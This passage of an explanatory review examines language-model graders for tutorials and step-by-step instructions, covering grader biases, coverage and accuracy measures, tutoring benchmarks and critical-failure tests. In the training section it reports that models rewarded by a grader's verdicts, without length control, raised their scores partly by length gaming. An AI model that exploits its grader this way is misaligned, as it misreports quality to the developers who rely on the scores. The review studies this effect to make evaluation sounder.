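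Narad and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that *HumorBench* scores are an upper bound on what the models can do. The grader's overall accuracy of 92% implies that only about 54 of the 300 judgments concerned wrong explanations. It therefore accepted about 8 wrong explanations and rejected about 16 right ones, which made its total slightly too low. With these error rates, a model's score comes out too high only if more than about 31% of its explanations are wrong.

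### Graders that are too strict

Other graders deduct too many points. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in a university course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a pipeline built on OpenAI's o3-mini each marked every answer. The pipeline had the rubric and the instructor's solution.

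The two assistants chose the same rubric level for the quality of the solution 86.7% of the time. The pipeline matched the graduate assistant 67.3% of the time and the undergraduate 62.7%. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed with each other on 93.3% of answers and with the pipeline on only 33.3%.

When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error. When the pipeline disagreed with them, it had often found a real error but treated it as more serious than they did. The pipeline also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's. When it penalized a different method, the reference answer had made the grading stricter, which could also happen with candidate D.

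The same thoroughness made the feedback useful. Thirteen other assistants compared the pipeline's comments with comments from people. They often saw the pipeline's comments on seriously flawed work as a good starting point, but found its comments on work that was already correct too long.

Newer graders are also strict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on seven sets of essays, dialogues and answers that people had rated on scales. In six of the seven sets, all three models gave lower scores on average than the human raters. The gap was widest for essays by language learners, where people gave one of the top two ratings 36.3% of the time and no language model did so more than 4.2% of the time.

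### What determines the direction of the error?

Gemini graded more leniently than the exam's markers, giving credit for work built on a wrong function, while o3-mini graded more strictly than the proof course's assistants, penalizing skipped steps that they excused. Both models had a reference solution and a rubric, and both often found the mistake. The direction of the error seems to depend mainly on whether the human markers are harsher or gentler than the model's default on matters that the rubric leaves open.

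The two studies used different models and subjects, so the comparison can't prove this. Rao and Callison-Burch reached a similar explanation from their ratings, which they also describe as exploratory. People may have followed conventions that were missing from the text the graders read. Strictness is not inevitable, since Perplexity's Decider, a model that picks from fixed options and writes no text, matched the essay ratings about as often as individual raters did. The reason for this remains unexplained.

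The marking scheme can also bias scores in one direction. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had experts write a penalty for each error they found in an answer, so a grader that missed an error could only raise the score. Four of the five graders were too lenient, by 2.0% to 6.6%, while GPT-5.4 was too strict by 1.1%.

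A grader could notice the wrong flag in candidate C, the Git tutorial with `--hard`, but treat it as one bad word in an otherwise sound tutorial and give it a 4. The 1-to-5 scale used earlier for the Git answers is meant to prevent this by specifying how much a harmful error lowers the score, which leaves less for the grader to decide.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The easiest remedy is to tell the grader to ignore length, formatting or tone. Soumik recommends such an instruction for formatting but didn't measure its effect. But *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports earlier findings that appeals to authority raised scores even when the prompt warned against them. A program that strips bold type and headings before grading is more dependable, as long as it keeps step numbers, which carry meaning in a tutorial.

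Making the grader reason step by step before its verdict has helped in some tests. It reduced Soumik's formatting effect from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a set of pairs in which the worse answer was superficially appealing, it raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%, but the gains for the other graders were small or zero. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, however, a step-by-step prompt made confident wording more effective, with a shift of 0.08 to 0.14. Evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference is also mixed.

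Prompt changes did little to improve the grading of exam answers in Mao and colleagues' study. Gemini's grade was off by two points or more on 28.7% of answers with the original prompt, 34.8% with an added verification phase and 31.2% with voting across several runs. They also showed the graders two marked answers to the same problem, but even the two best graders matched the expert less than 40% of the time. Two examples may be too few to convey an exam's conventions, so a written rule for each common error is still worth trying.

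Asking a grader to score each quality separately has so far had little effect on its agreement with people. Soumik asked for scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth alongside the verdict. Agreement changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The grader could still let clarity influence its verdict. A developer who wants to know only whether an answer is correct can use the accuracy score and ignore the others, although the score for one quality can influence the score for another.

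*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a statistical adjustment for length that estimates how often a model would win if length had no effect. The adjustment brought rankings closer to those from users' votes. Another method compares answers of matched length. Both methods apply to comparisons between two answers and don't correct the score of a single answer marked against a reference. None of the prompting methods Soumik tested reduced the length effect in all five graders.

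Using a grader from another model family addresses self-preference directly. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving one family for grading, but warns that models trained on much the same text may still share preferences. A panel of graders from several families is another option, but it costs more to run. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of graders from five families, self-preference fell and accuracy held steady or rose, mostly because the panel included accurate graders and less because it was diverse.

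Panels are much weaker against errors that all the graders make. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident mistakes that Jev, another model of the same kind as Decider, made on the rating scales. The language models from three vendors repeated 96% of them, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. No panel was significantly more accurate than its best single member. For most developers, one accurate grader from a family that wrote none of the candidate answers is therefore a better use of money than a panel.

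## Why does tutorial-style text fit a short reference badly?

A short reference usually contains two or three facts, while a tutorial makes many claims. A grader with only the reference can check whether the tutorial includes those facts, but not whether its other claims are true, and those may include a serious error. The tutorial may also use a different method, or explain the right method at the wrong level for its reader.

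### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage is the share of reference points that the candidate conveys. Accuracy is the share of the candidate's claims that are true. Papers on long answers often call the reference points "nuggets" and accuracy "factual precision", as *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) does.

The Git reference has three points: the command is `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, it removes the commit, and the changes stay staged. Candidates B and C, the two tutorials that differ only in the flag, each make six claims.

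| Claim | In the reference? | B (`--soft`) | C (`--hard`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git log` shows whether the commit is the latest one | No | True | True |
| The command undoes the last commit | Yes | True | True |
| The command keeps the changes | Yes | True | False |
| `git status` will list the changes under "Changes to be committed" | Yes | True | False |
| You shouldn't do this to a commit you have pushed to a shared repository | No | True | True |
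| Other people may have built on a pushed commit | No | True | True |

Neither tutorial states the third claim, but both imply it by offering the command as the answer to a question about how to keep the changes.

Candidate B conveys all three reference points. C gives the wrong command but conveys the other two points, because it tells the reader to expect the changes under "Changes to be committed", Git's heading for staged changes. A, which is only the correct command, conveys one point and makes two claims, both true.

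| Candidate | Coverage | Accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bare command) | 1/3 | 2/2 | 0.67 |
| B (tutorial, `--soft`) | 3/3 | 6/6 | 1.00 |
| C (tutorial, `--hard`) | 2/3 | 4/6 | 0.67 |

A and C have the same average, although A does what the reader wants and C deletes the reader's work. The harmonic mean, which token F1 uses to combine precision and recall, even scores C higher than A (0.67 versus 0.50).

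A grader following common-sense instructions could easily arrive at C's coverage, though it may look too generous. Under the prompt in *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, the grader labels the coverage of each reference point as full, partial or none, judges only what the answer explicitly contains, and gives no credit for a point the answer contradicts. C would lose the point about the command but could keep the one about staging, because its statement about `git status` is false only in light of what `--hard` does.

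Extra text can also raise C's accuracy. With 14 more true claims, C would have 18 true claims out of 20, or 90%, but following it would still delete the reader's work. An answer with k false claims out of n has an accuracy of 1 − k/n, which approaches 1 as true claims are added.

Weighting reference points by importance helps. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) does this, and on a dataset of long review summaries its scores were less sensitive to added noise and to length than those of other methods. If the command in the Git reference carried 80% of the weight and the other two points 10% each, coverage would be 80% for A and 20% for C. Grading by critical failure is stricter, because one fatal error fails the whole answer.

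Accuracy is harder to measure than coverage. Half of the claims in the table above have no counterpart in the reference, so the grader needs its own knowledge or another source, such as Git's manual, to check them. A grader that ignores claims it can't check will let false ones pass, but one that marks them down will penalize B for a useful warning.

A tutorial that uses a different method from the reference can differ from it in several places at once. A tutorial based on candidate D's command, `git reset HEAD~1`, would tell the reader to look under "Changes not staged for commit" and might add a `git add` step. Every claim in it could be true, but it would convey only one of the three reference points, and its average would be 0.67, the same as C's. This problem is less likely when the reference points describe the result the reader needs, such as "the changes survive", rather than one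 command's behaviour.

### Longer answers cover more

Coverage doesn't penalise extra text, so a longer answer has more chances to include each point. *ResearchQA* (2025) grades answers to scholarly questions against rubrics derived from survey papers. Coverage rose with length up to about 2,000 words, eight times the benchmark's usual limit of 250.

In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in reports of up to 1,024 words that their seven systems wrote for a public evaluation. Within a topic, the rank correlation between length and coverage averaged 0.42 when people wrote the rubric and 0.72 when software generated the points. The systems differed in more than length, so the correlation doesn't prove that length alone raised the scores.

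*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) separates the two explanations. For each of six graders, the median correlation between length and score among answers to the same question was between 0.60 and 0.74. But two models had almost equal average scores, 0.868 and 0.875, even though one wrote answers more than twice as long as the other's. The graders rewarded answers for meeting criteria, and longer answers to the same question tended to meet more of them. These answers were about 230 to 520 characters long, so the result may not hold for full tutorials.

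A coverage grader can therefore work as intended and still favour long answers. This is a fault if readers don't want the extra points, and the people who compared reports in the public evaluation didn't always want them. In the first batch of 17 topics, a system based on GPT-5.6 Sol covered 88.7% of the rubric's points and one based on the open-weight model GLM-5 covered 82.1%, but human assessors preferred the GLM-5 system on 13 of the 17.

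The GLM-5 reports were shorter, at 805 words against 951, and their sentences averaged 22 words against 35. But Zendel and colleagues found that neither length nor readability predicted the topics on which the preference was strongest, so the reason remains unclear. In a second batch, assessors listed the important points before comparing the reports, and their preference leaned towards the GPT-5.6 system, though not significantly. Making the list may have led them to value coverage more, but the second batch also used different topics.

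### Grading answers to 170 student questions

*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* shows what happens when a grader compares teaching answers with an expert's. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt sampled 200 of the 1,140 questions that students in an introductory Python course had asked in one semester through the learning platform Dodona. They dropped 30 that contained personal information or were unsuitable for other reasons, such as missing context.

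An expert wrote a reference for each of the remaining 170 questions, identifying the problem and guiding the student towards a fix without giving a full solution. In one example, a student's program that calculated distances on the globe called `math.radians(x1)` but never stored the result. The reference explains that the program must assign the value to a variable, and shows the line `x = math.radians(x)`.

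The grader works from teaching points, the ideas in the reference that a good explanation must convey. In this example, the teaching points are that the student should store the result and that the variable never changes unless they do. The grader lists the core points, the missing points and any unnecessary extra points, writes a short justification, and then gives a score from 0 to 5.

| Score | What earns it |
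|---|---|
| 5 | All the information in the reference, or an equivalent solution |
| 4 | All the core ideas, with a detail added or missing |
| 3 | The main ideas, with a few extra details or one significant point missing |
| 2 | Partial overlap, with too much unnecessary detail or at least two key points missing |
| 1 | Very little overlap, or incorrect information |
| 0 | Unrelated or misleading, with none of the key points |

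A score of 3 or more means that the answer is fit to show to a student.

Extra material and gaps both lower the score on this scale, so a 3 can mean a complete answer with some padding or a concise answer with a gap. A developer would fix those problems in opposite ways. Git candidate A would probably get a 4, and B a 3 because of its added checks and warning. C should get a 1 for incorrect information, if the grader recognises the error.

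The researchers calibrated the grader on 100 answers from language models. Half came from a run without a length limit and were often padded. The other half came from a run that asked for at most 100 words unless more detail was essential, and sometimes left out teaching points. An expert scored all 100, and the researchers reworded the grading prompt until further changes no longer brought the grader's scores closer to the expert's.

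The final grader's exact agreement with the expert (55%), weighted kappa (0.655) and correlation (0.82) all come from the same 100 answers the researchers used to tune the prompt, so agreement on new answers could be lower.

The grader sees only the two answers, not the student's question, the code or the assignment. For the distance program, one generated answer explained the `math.radians` problem correctly and added that the program should round the distance instead of truncating it. The grader and the expert both gave it a 4 because the advice about rounding was extra. But the assignment asks for the distance to the nearest whole kilometre, and the student's code truncates it with `int()`, so the result would be too low whenever the fraction was a half or more. The extra advice would have fixed a second bug that the reference didn't mention. The agreement statistics count the matching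 4s as a success for the grader.

### Do models answer students better than teachers?

Teachers had answered 134 of the 170 questions during the course, and the researchers ran those replies through the same grader.

| Source of the answers | Average score | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 2.93 | 41% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.34 | 52% | 82% |

Gemma-27B, a 2024 model that can run locally, averaged only 1.82. Among the newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, only GPT-5 mini scored below the teachers. Van Mullem and colleagues conclude that language models outperform human educators on this task.

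The results support the narrower conclusion that the models' answers were closer to the expert's references. The researchers had refined the answering prompt on the same questions with the same grader, which gave the models an advantage over the teachers. The teachers were replying under time pressure, and a student who didn't understand a short reply could ask again. The models' averages also include 36 questions that no teacher had answered, mostly because the student had solved the problem or no longer needed help.

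The score also doesn't measure whether an answer gives away too much. The expert's references avoid full solutions, but the grading prompt has no rule against them. A reply containing the whole corrected program would convey the teaching point, and the grader might treat the rest as a few extra details and give it a 3.

Giving away the solution may harm learning. The paper cites an earlier study of beginners using a code generator, who most often requested the whole solution with a single prompt. Students who took this approach scored lower on a later test, while those who wrote part of the code by hand tended to do better. Weaker students may have been more likely to ask for a full solution, so the comparison doesn't prove that receiving it caused the lower scores, but it does give a developer good reason to score separately whether an answer gives away the solution. On Dodona, a teacher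 reviews and edits the model's draft before the student receives it.

### When is extra explanation a fault?

Human graders also mark down correct answers for saying too much. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, tested nine models on 50 conceptual questions from a university course taught in the programming language OCaml. Each model answered every question five times. People graded the answers for understanding, strategy and readability, in that order of importance, and an answer needed a concise explanation to reach the top level for readability.

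The prompts asked for concise explanations, but the answers were still often verbose. When a question asked for a tail-recursive program (one whose recursive call is its last step), Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash often wrote both a tail-recursive and an ordinary version, followed by a long explanation of why tail recursion matters. The graders put these answers at the second of four levels even though they answered the main question correctly. Overall, o3-mini reached the top level on 80% of its answers and GPT-4o on 58.4%. Because verbosity can keep a correct answer out of the top level, these percentages understate how often the models were right.

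The ordinary recursive version is padding for a student who only wants the program, but comparing it with the tail-recursive version could be the most useful part of the answer for one who doesn't yet see the point of tail recursion. A grader can't tell which kind of student asked unless the prompt describes the learner.

Models have trouble adjusting explanations to the learner. In user studies for *ELI-Why* (2025), a benchmark of "why" questions, GPT-4's explanations often missed the intended educational level and didn't give advanced learners enough information. Git tutorial B has a similar problem. An experienced programmer has to read past the `git log` step to find the flag, while a beginner may not know what a shared repository is. The short reference is the same for both readers, so comparing B with it won't reveal either problem.

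Recent tutoring benchmarks add criteria for some of these qualities. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tests small models as tutors for middle-school students who program with visual blocks. *MMTutorBench* (2025) covers mathematics, *TACT* (2026) covers English lessons, and *TutorCaseBench* (2026) covers students with challenging behaviour. These benchmarks differ greatly in how they treat material beyond the required content.

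| Benchmark or study | Treatment of extra material |
|---|---|
| *ResearchQA* | No direct penalty, but a limit of 250 words |
| *TutorCaseBench* | No direct penalty; meeting one criterion is enough to succeed |
| Programming course | Lowers the single 0-to-5 score |
| *CSTutorBench* | Lowers a separate score for conciseness |
| *MMTutorBench* | Lowers separate scores for brevity and for keeping to the next step |
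| *TACT* | Giving away the answer lowers a separate score |

The rule in *TutorCaseBench* favors long responses the most, because a tutor that suggests several strategies has several chances to meet a criterion. Separate scores for accuracy and conciseness are more useful to a developer than a single average, which would not show whether a weak tutor needed better facts or a shorter reply. On *CSTutorBench*, accuracy ranged from 41% to 94% across 11 models, and conciseness from 0% to 100%.

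A detailed rubric also seems to bring the grader's scores closer to those of human experts. On *MMTutorBench*, the rubric-based grader's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.73, compared with 0.63 for a standard language-model grader.

### Do explanations with higher ratings teach better?

Expert agreement doesn't show that an explanation helps anyone learn. To find that out, researchers have to give people the explanation and test what they can do afterwards.

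Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose a test that splits the possible faults roughly in half. One group learned from examples alone, another also read explanations from a pipeline of language models, and a third read short explanations by experts. The analysis included 144 people.

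Three language models had rated the pipeline's explanations highly. In two earlier teaching tasks, they rated its text above handwritten templates that had already helped people learn, and criticized the templates for lacking context and depth. In the trial, however, the pipeline's explanations gave no significant advantage over learning from examples alone, on circuits or on two related tasks.

The experts' explanations had no significant effect across all participants either. But among the 56 people who had started well, those who read the experts' explanations chose better circuit tests than the other two groups. Ai and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs repeating. They suggest that the pipeline's longer explanations took more effort to absorb than the task itself required, and the graders' criteria included no penalty for that effort.

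Students' own ratings may miss differences too. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 971 students to read either three general summaries of a short program or three explanations with different emphases (what the code does, the concept behind it and the program's goal). Students who read the varied set did about 8 percentage points better on open questions for each of three programs, but the difference was not significant after a statistical correction. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the groups, so if the gain is real, the ratings did not reflect it.

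Expert ratings capture some real differences between tutors. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 2,383 people improved on questions from the GRE, an American graduate-school entrance exam, after an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did and was statistically equivalent to human tutoring. In a separate study, 51 expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems. On the mathematics questions, students disputed fewer answers from the AI tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred.

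Highly rated models didn't always produce the largest learning gains. Anthropic's models did well in the experts' comparisons and on an automatic score for teaching behaviour in conversations. But among students who began with the strongest mathematics scores, four of the five largest average gains came from Google's Gemini models, although this comparison was exploratory. Northcutt and colleagues point out that the conversation score also favours wordy tutors, because it gives full credit for a behaviour that appears only once.

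Few developers can run an experiment with thousands of participants. An easier option is to look at what students do next. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 10,235 code submissions to compare two tutors in a university programming course. Both tutors used GPT-4, but the newer one first looked for the student's error in a list of common misconceptions.

Both tutors met the desired standard at least 88% of the time on every rubric criterion, including whether the tutor revealed the answer, and they never differed by more than 6 points. Students' behaviour differed more. On all five assignments, the share of feedback sentences that influenced a student's next edit was 9 to 21 points higher with the newer tutor. Students also applied more of that advice correctly with the newer tutor on the first assignment (56% against 26%), but slightly less on the fourth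 (56% against 60%).

These behavioural measures correlated more closely with students' helpfulness ratings than the rubric scores did. The two tutors ran in different years, so some of the gap may come from differences between the students. A student can also apply advice correctly without learning, for example by pasting in a complete solution they don't understand. Having students solve a later problem without help would be a better test of learning.

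## Can step-by-step instructions be graded by looking for failures?

Coverage and accuracy are averages, so they can hide the one error that makes a tutorial harmful. In How2Everything, Chang and colleagues instead have the grader look only for critical failures, meaning errors or omissions serious enough to stop a reader who follows the steps from reaching the goal.

### How the test works

Chang and colleagues started with 980,000 web pages that a classifier had labelled as tutorials or how-to guides, spread over 14 topics from food to law. GPT-4.1 extracted a goal and an ordered list of steps from each suitable page, filtered out procedures that would be hard to grade, and made the goals more specific. It also listed the resources each procedure uses, such as tools and ingredients. This produced 351,162 procedures and cost $5,717. The benchmark, How2Bench, contains 500 procedures from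 each topic.

A model taking the test receives the goal, the resources and the number of steps in the reference. It must write exactly that many steps, each a short sentence with one main action. The grader compares them with the reference and lists every critical failure, such as a missing action, a harmful extra one, a contradiction, or wording too vague to follow. A procedure passes if the list is empty. The model's score, How2Score, is its success rate:

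score = procedures with no critical failure / all procedures graded

In one example, the goal is to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment. In the reference, the seller notifies the co-owners and then waits 30 days so they have time to buy the share first. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote five sensible-looking steps involving a notary, a letter and a receipt, but left out the wait, and the grader failed the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 passed. Their answers mentioned a waiting period set by law, but not its length.

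### Grading B, C and D for failures

C fails this test because its command deletes the changes the reader asked to keep, no matter how many true sentences surround it. B should pass because the grading prompt allows neutral or practical extra steps, and B's checks with `git log` and `git status` are practical.

Whether D passes depends on how the goal is worded. It passes if the goal is to undo the commit and keep the changes. But GPT-4.1 rewrites each goal so that the reference steps are almost the only way to reach it. For the Git question, the rewritten goal could be "undo the last commit and leave its changes staged", which D doesn't do. B, C and D together would score 2/3 with the original goal and 1/3 with the rewritten one.

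One rule in the prompt doesn't suit commands. The grader must base its decision on the goal and the reference and use as little outside knowledge as possible. The Git reference doesn't explain what `--hard` does, so a grader that followed this rule strictly could see that C's command is different but not that the difference is fatal. It also couldn't tell that D's command is harmless. A language model will probably use what it knows about Git anyway.

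The prompt also counts some faults that are hardly critical. One of its examples marks a head lice treatment as a failure because it repeats the shampooing step, which wastes time but wouldn't obviously stop the treatment from working.

### Do people agree on what is critical?

Annotators found the definition hard to apply at first, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.273 in pilots with 300 annotations. Some treated any difference from the reference as critical, while others missed clear failures because the text read well. Chang and colleagues improved the training material and selected the three people who did best on a short qualification test. Their alpha was 0.593 on the final 200 procedures. It fell to 0.307 when agreement required marking the first failure in the same place, so the score is based only on whether there is a failure.

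Even 0.593 is well below 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. Five language models matched the majority verdict of the three people on 76.5% to 83.0% of the procedures. Each person, compared with the other two, matched on 84.7% to 88.5%. GPT-5, the best of the models at 83.0%, was therefore almost as reliable as another trained annotator. With only 200 procedures, the margin of error on that figure is about 5 points either way, so small differences between graders could be due to chance.

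These numbers are good enough for comparing models over thousands of procedures, because random grading errors largely average out, but they are too low to justify trusting a single verdict. Even the best grader disagreed with the majority on about one procedure in six. The low agreement on location also makes the test a poor guide to which step a writer should fix first.

### The 8B grader

A grader behind a company's API can change or disappear, which makes old scores hard to reproduce. Chang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate GPT-5's verdicts. They ran GPT-5 twice on each training example and kept the roughly 73,000 that got the same verdict both times. The trained grader, How2Judge, agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of the 200 human-graded procedures and with the human majority on 80.5%. Grading the whole benchmark with GPT-5 costs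 only about $15, so for ordinary evaluation How2Judge's main advantage is that it doesn't change.

How2Judge's error rate depends on what it is grading. Among the 200 procedures, it passed about 20% of those that people had marked as failures. If it passed that share of every model's failures, every model would score at least about 20%, but an early version of a 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.06%. Broken text is much easier to reject than a plausible procedure with one missing step.

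To check for self-preference, Chang and colleagues regraded answers from GPT, Gemini and Claude models with How2Judge, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All four graders ranked the models in the same order. With How2Judge as the grader, GPT-5 scored 68.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.1%. Models separated by smaller gaps could still change places under another grader.

### Training a model on the verdicts

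Chang and colleagues also used How2Judge's verdicts as a reward for training three models on 100,000 other procedures. The models earned two additional rewards, one for writing the right number of numbered steps and one for staying close to the reference's length. The length reward was

reward = 1 if |r − 1| ≤ 0.2, and otherwise exp(−5 × (|r − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8)

where r is the length of the answer divided by the length of the reference. An answer 1.5 times as long as the reference would earn only about 0.15.

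Success rates rose by 10 to 13 points with all three rewards. Two of the models were also trained without the length reward. The table shows their success rates, with average length relative to the reference in brackets.

| Model | Before training | Trained with length reward | Trained without length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% | 43.5% (1.01) | 54.4% (1.34) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 48.6% (1.00) | 67.0% (1.53) |

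Without length control, the small Qwen3-8B came within a point of GPT-5. Chang and colleagues attribute the extra gain to length gaming. In earlier experiments, they found that rewriting a procedure in more words could raise its score even when they tried to add no information. In the ordinary benchmark runs, an extra 10 percentage points of length relative to the reference was also associated with roughly 10% to 20% higher odds of passing.

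But some of the extra gain may be real. A longer step has room for a time or a temperature, and missing details like these are a common reason for failure. Human grading of the long procedures would help separate better instructions from padding. Until then, developers who use this reward should control length, because they can't rely on the grader to ignore it.

The gains from training with length control also appeared when other graders marked the same answers.

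| Trained model | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% → 43.5% | 27.1% → 36.3% | 15.7% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% → 48.6% | 32.6% → 41.4% | 20.1% → 28.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 27.3% → 37.9% | 20.6% → 31.7% | 13.5% → 20.3% |

The models therefore learned more than how to exploit How2Judge's quirks. But all three graders used the same definition and references, so they could share some mistakes. The table also shows that Gemini passed only about half as many procedures as How2Judge did, so a success rate means little unless the grader is named.

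### StepBench and the order of steps

*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the failure test to 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow. The model being tested receives only the goal, not the number of steps to write. The grader, StepEval, is another version of Qwen3-8B trained on GPT-5's verdicts.

Human validation gave results close to those for How2Everything. Three annotators graded 200 plans, with an agreement alpha of 0.612. GPT-5 matched their majority judgment on 85.5% of the plans and StepEval on 82.5%. Since agreement was similar on different procedures, much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the definition of a critical failure.

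One example resembles candidate D. The goal is to find out how long a Linux computer has been running, and the reference uses the command `uptime -p`. A model wrote `uptime` without the flag, and StepEval passed it because the output still contains the answer, although in a different format.

StepBench also has five diagnostic tasks built from the same procedures. Models must choose the missing last step, choose a step missing from anywhere in the list, find a wrong step, put shuffled steps back in order, or write the next step. For each model, the table compares the share of full plans that StepEval passed with the share of shuffled procedures that the model restored to exactly the reference order.

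| Model | Valid plans | Exact order restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5% | 58.7% |
| Command A Reasoning | 82.0% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.8% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.2% | 38.0% |

A model can write a valid plan for 92.1% of goals but sort the steps correctly for only 63.0%. Much of the gap may come from the scoring. StepEval accepts a different order if it doesn't affect the outcome, but the sorting task accepts only the reference order. For example, a Bolivian stew recipe in How2Everything has one step for cooking potatoes and another for cooking corn in a separate pan. The cook can do either first, but a model that swapped them would get no credit on the sorting task.

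Restoring the exact order also gets harder with length because longer procedures have more possible orders. A random guess is right half the time for two steps and about once in 363,000 attempts for nine. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the exact order of 86.8% of the two-step procedures and 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Its score for partial agreement fell only from 86.8 to 76.6 out of 100, so it often came close to the reference order on long procedures.

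Models do have trouble with order, though. *To Skip, to Swap or to Not Swap?* (2026) tested whether seven families of language models could tell if steps in manuals are sequential, interchangeable or optional. None of them consistently applied the rule that a pair of steps can't be both sequential and interchangeable. A fairer sorting test would mark which steps depend on which and accept any order that respects those dependencies.

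Across the 14 model configurations that Rahmani and colleagues tested, sorting accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the share of valid plans. A developer could therefore use sorting, which needs no language-model grader, as a first estimate of which models write better plans. It would be less reliable for judging any one model. Qwen3 4B sorted slightly better than a later version of itself (38.0% against 35.2%) but wrote far fewer valid plans (11.2% against 57.3%).

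Finding errors was hard too. When the researchers replaced one step with a step from another procedure in the same category, the best model found the replacement only 71.1% of the time. This suggests that a model can be good at writing instructions but poor at checking them. The models had no reference for this task, so the figure doesn't measure their accuracy as reference-based graders.

### Comparing the failure test with word overlap

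Rahmani and colleagues use ROUGE and BERTScore only as secondary measures because a valid procedure can differ greatly from the reference. The apartment example shows the problem. Token F1, calculated in the same way as for the Git answers, gives these scores:

| Procedure | Failure test | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Pass | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fail | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | Pass | 0.36 |

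Gemini's procedure leaves out the waiting period, but it scores higher than one of the valid procedures because it shares enough legal vocabulary with the reference. Any pass mark low enough to pass both valid procedures would also pass Gemini's.

Some overlap measures also can't detect a change of order. *ROSCOE* (2022) altered step-by-step reasoning in several ways and tested whether existing measures detected the changes. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, scored 0.000 for detecting shuffled or swapped steps, because the words hadn't changed. ROUGE-L and BERTScore both scored 1.000. Reordering is much easier to detect when the altered text otherwise copies the reference than when a model has written its own version.

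### Limits of the failure test

How2Bench fixes the number of steps, which makes answers easier to compare, but people asking for help rarely specify a number. The limit may also cause some failures, since Gemini might have included the waiting period if it had been allowed a sixth step. The format leaves little room for the reasons and warnings that make a text a tutorial, and B's advice about pushed commits isn't a step. StepBench lets the model choose the number of steps but instructs it to leave out explanations.

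The Git question could not appear in How2Bench, whose filters remove procedures that centre on named software, require typing in a terminal or have fewer than five steps. Chang and colleagues exclude software tasks because these depend on what is on the screen and change between versions, which makes them hard to check without running them. StepBench includes software tasks, and its two largest categories are "Android" and "computers and electronics". It is therefore more relevant to technical instructions, although its median procedure has only four steps.

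How2Bench includes specialist procedures, but Chang and colleagues left those out of the 200 that people graded, so we can infer little from the human agreement figures about the grader's accuracy on specialist work. One laboratory example gives reason to doubt that accuracy. The reference for copying a ring of DNA lists exact temperatures, times and numbers of cycles, which Gemini and Claude both left out. Gemini wrote only that the program should be "optimized" for the task, and Claude wrote only "appropriate cycling conditions", but the grader failed Gemini's answer and passed Claude's.

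References can also be faulty. GPT-4.1 accepted 96.6% of the How2Bench references as reasonable ways to reach their goals, but the same model had extracted and filtered them. For StepBench, a majority of three annotators judged 81.5% of a sample of references correct. Their test was stricter because the edited reference had to keep every necessary step, drop unnecessary ones and follow a logical order. The human figure is still the more useful warning. Both grading prompts describe the reference as guaranteed to achieve the goal, which gives the grader little reason to question it.

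Scores can also depend on which procedures the test uses. On 214 wikiHow procedures from 2026, the share of valid plans was 16.2 points lower on average than on the main set, after adjustment for category and number of steps. The models may have memorised some older articles, but the newer goals were also shorter and may have been less specific. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, training a model on the source pages up to ten times raised its score by at most 6.1 points. Memorisation therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, although the two projects tested different models.

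Finally, the failure test detects unclear instructions only when nobody could use them. A well-organised tutorial and a tedious one can both pass. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) makes finer distinctions by giving each step of a plan a score from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more serious errors. These scores help to locate a weak step, but averaging them could again hide a fatal error.

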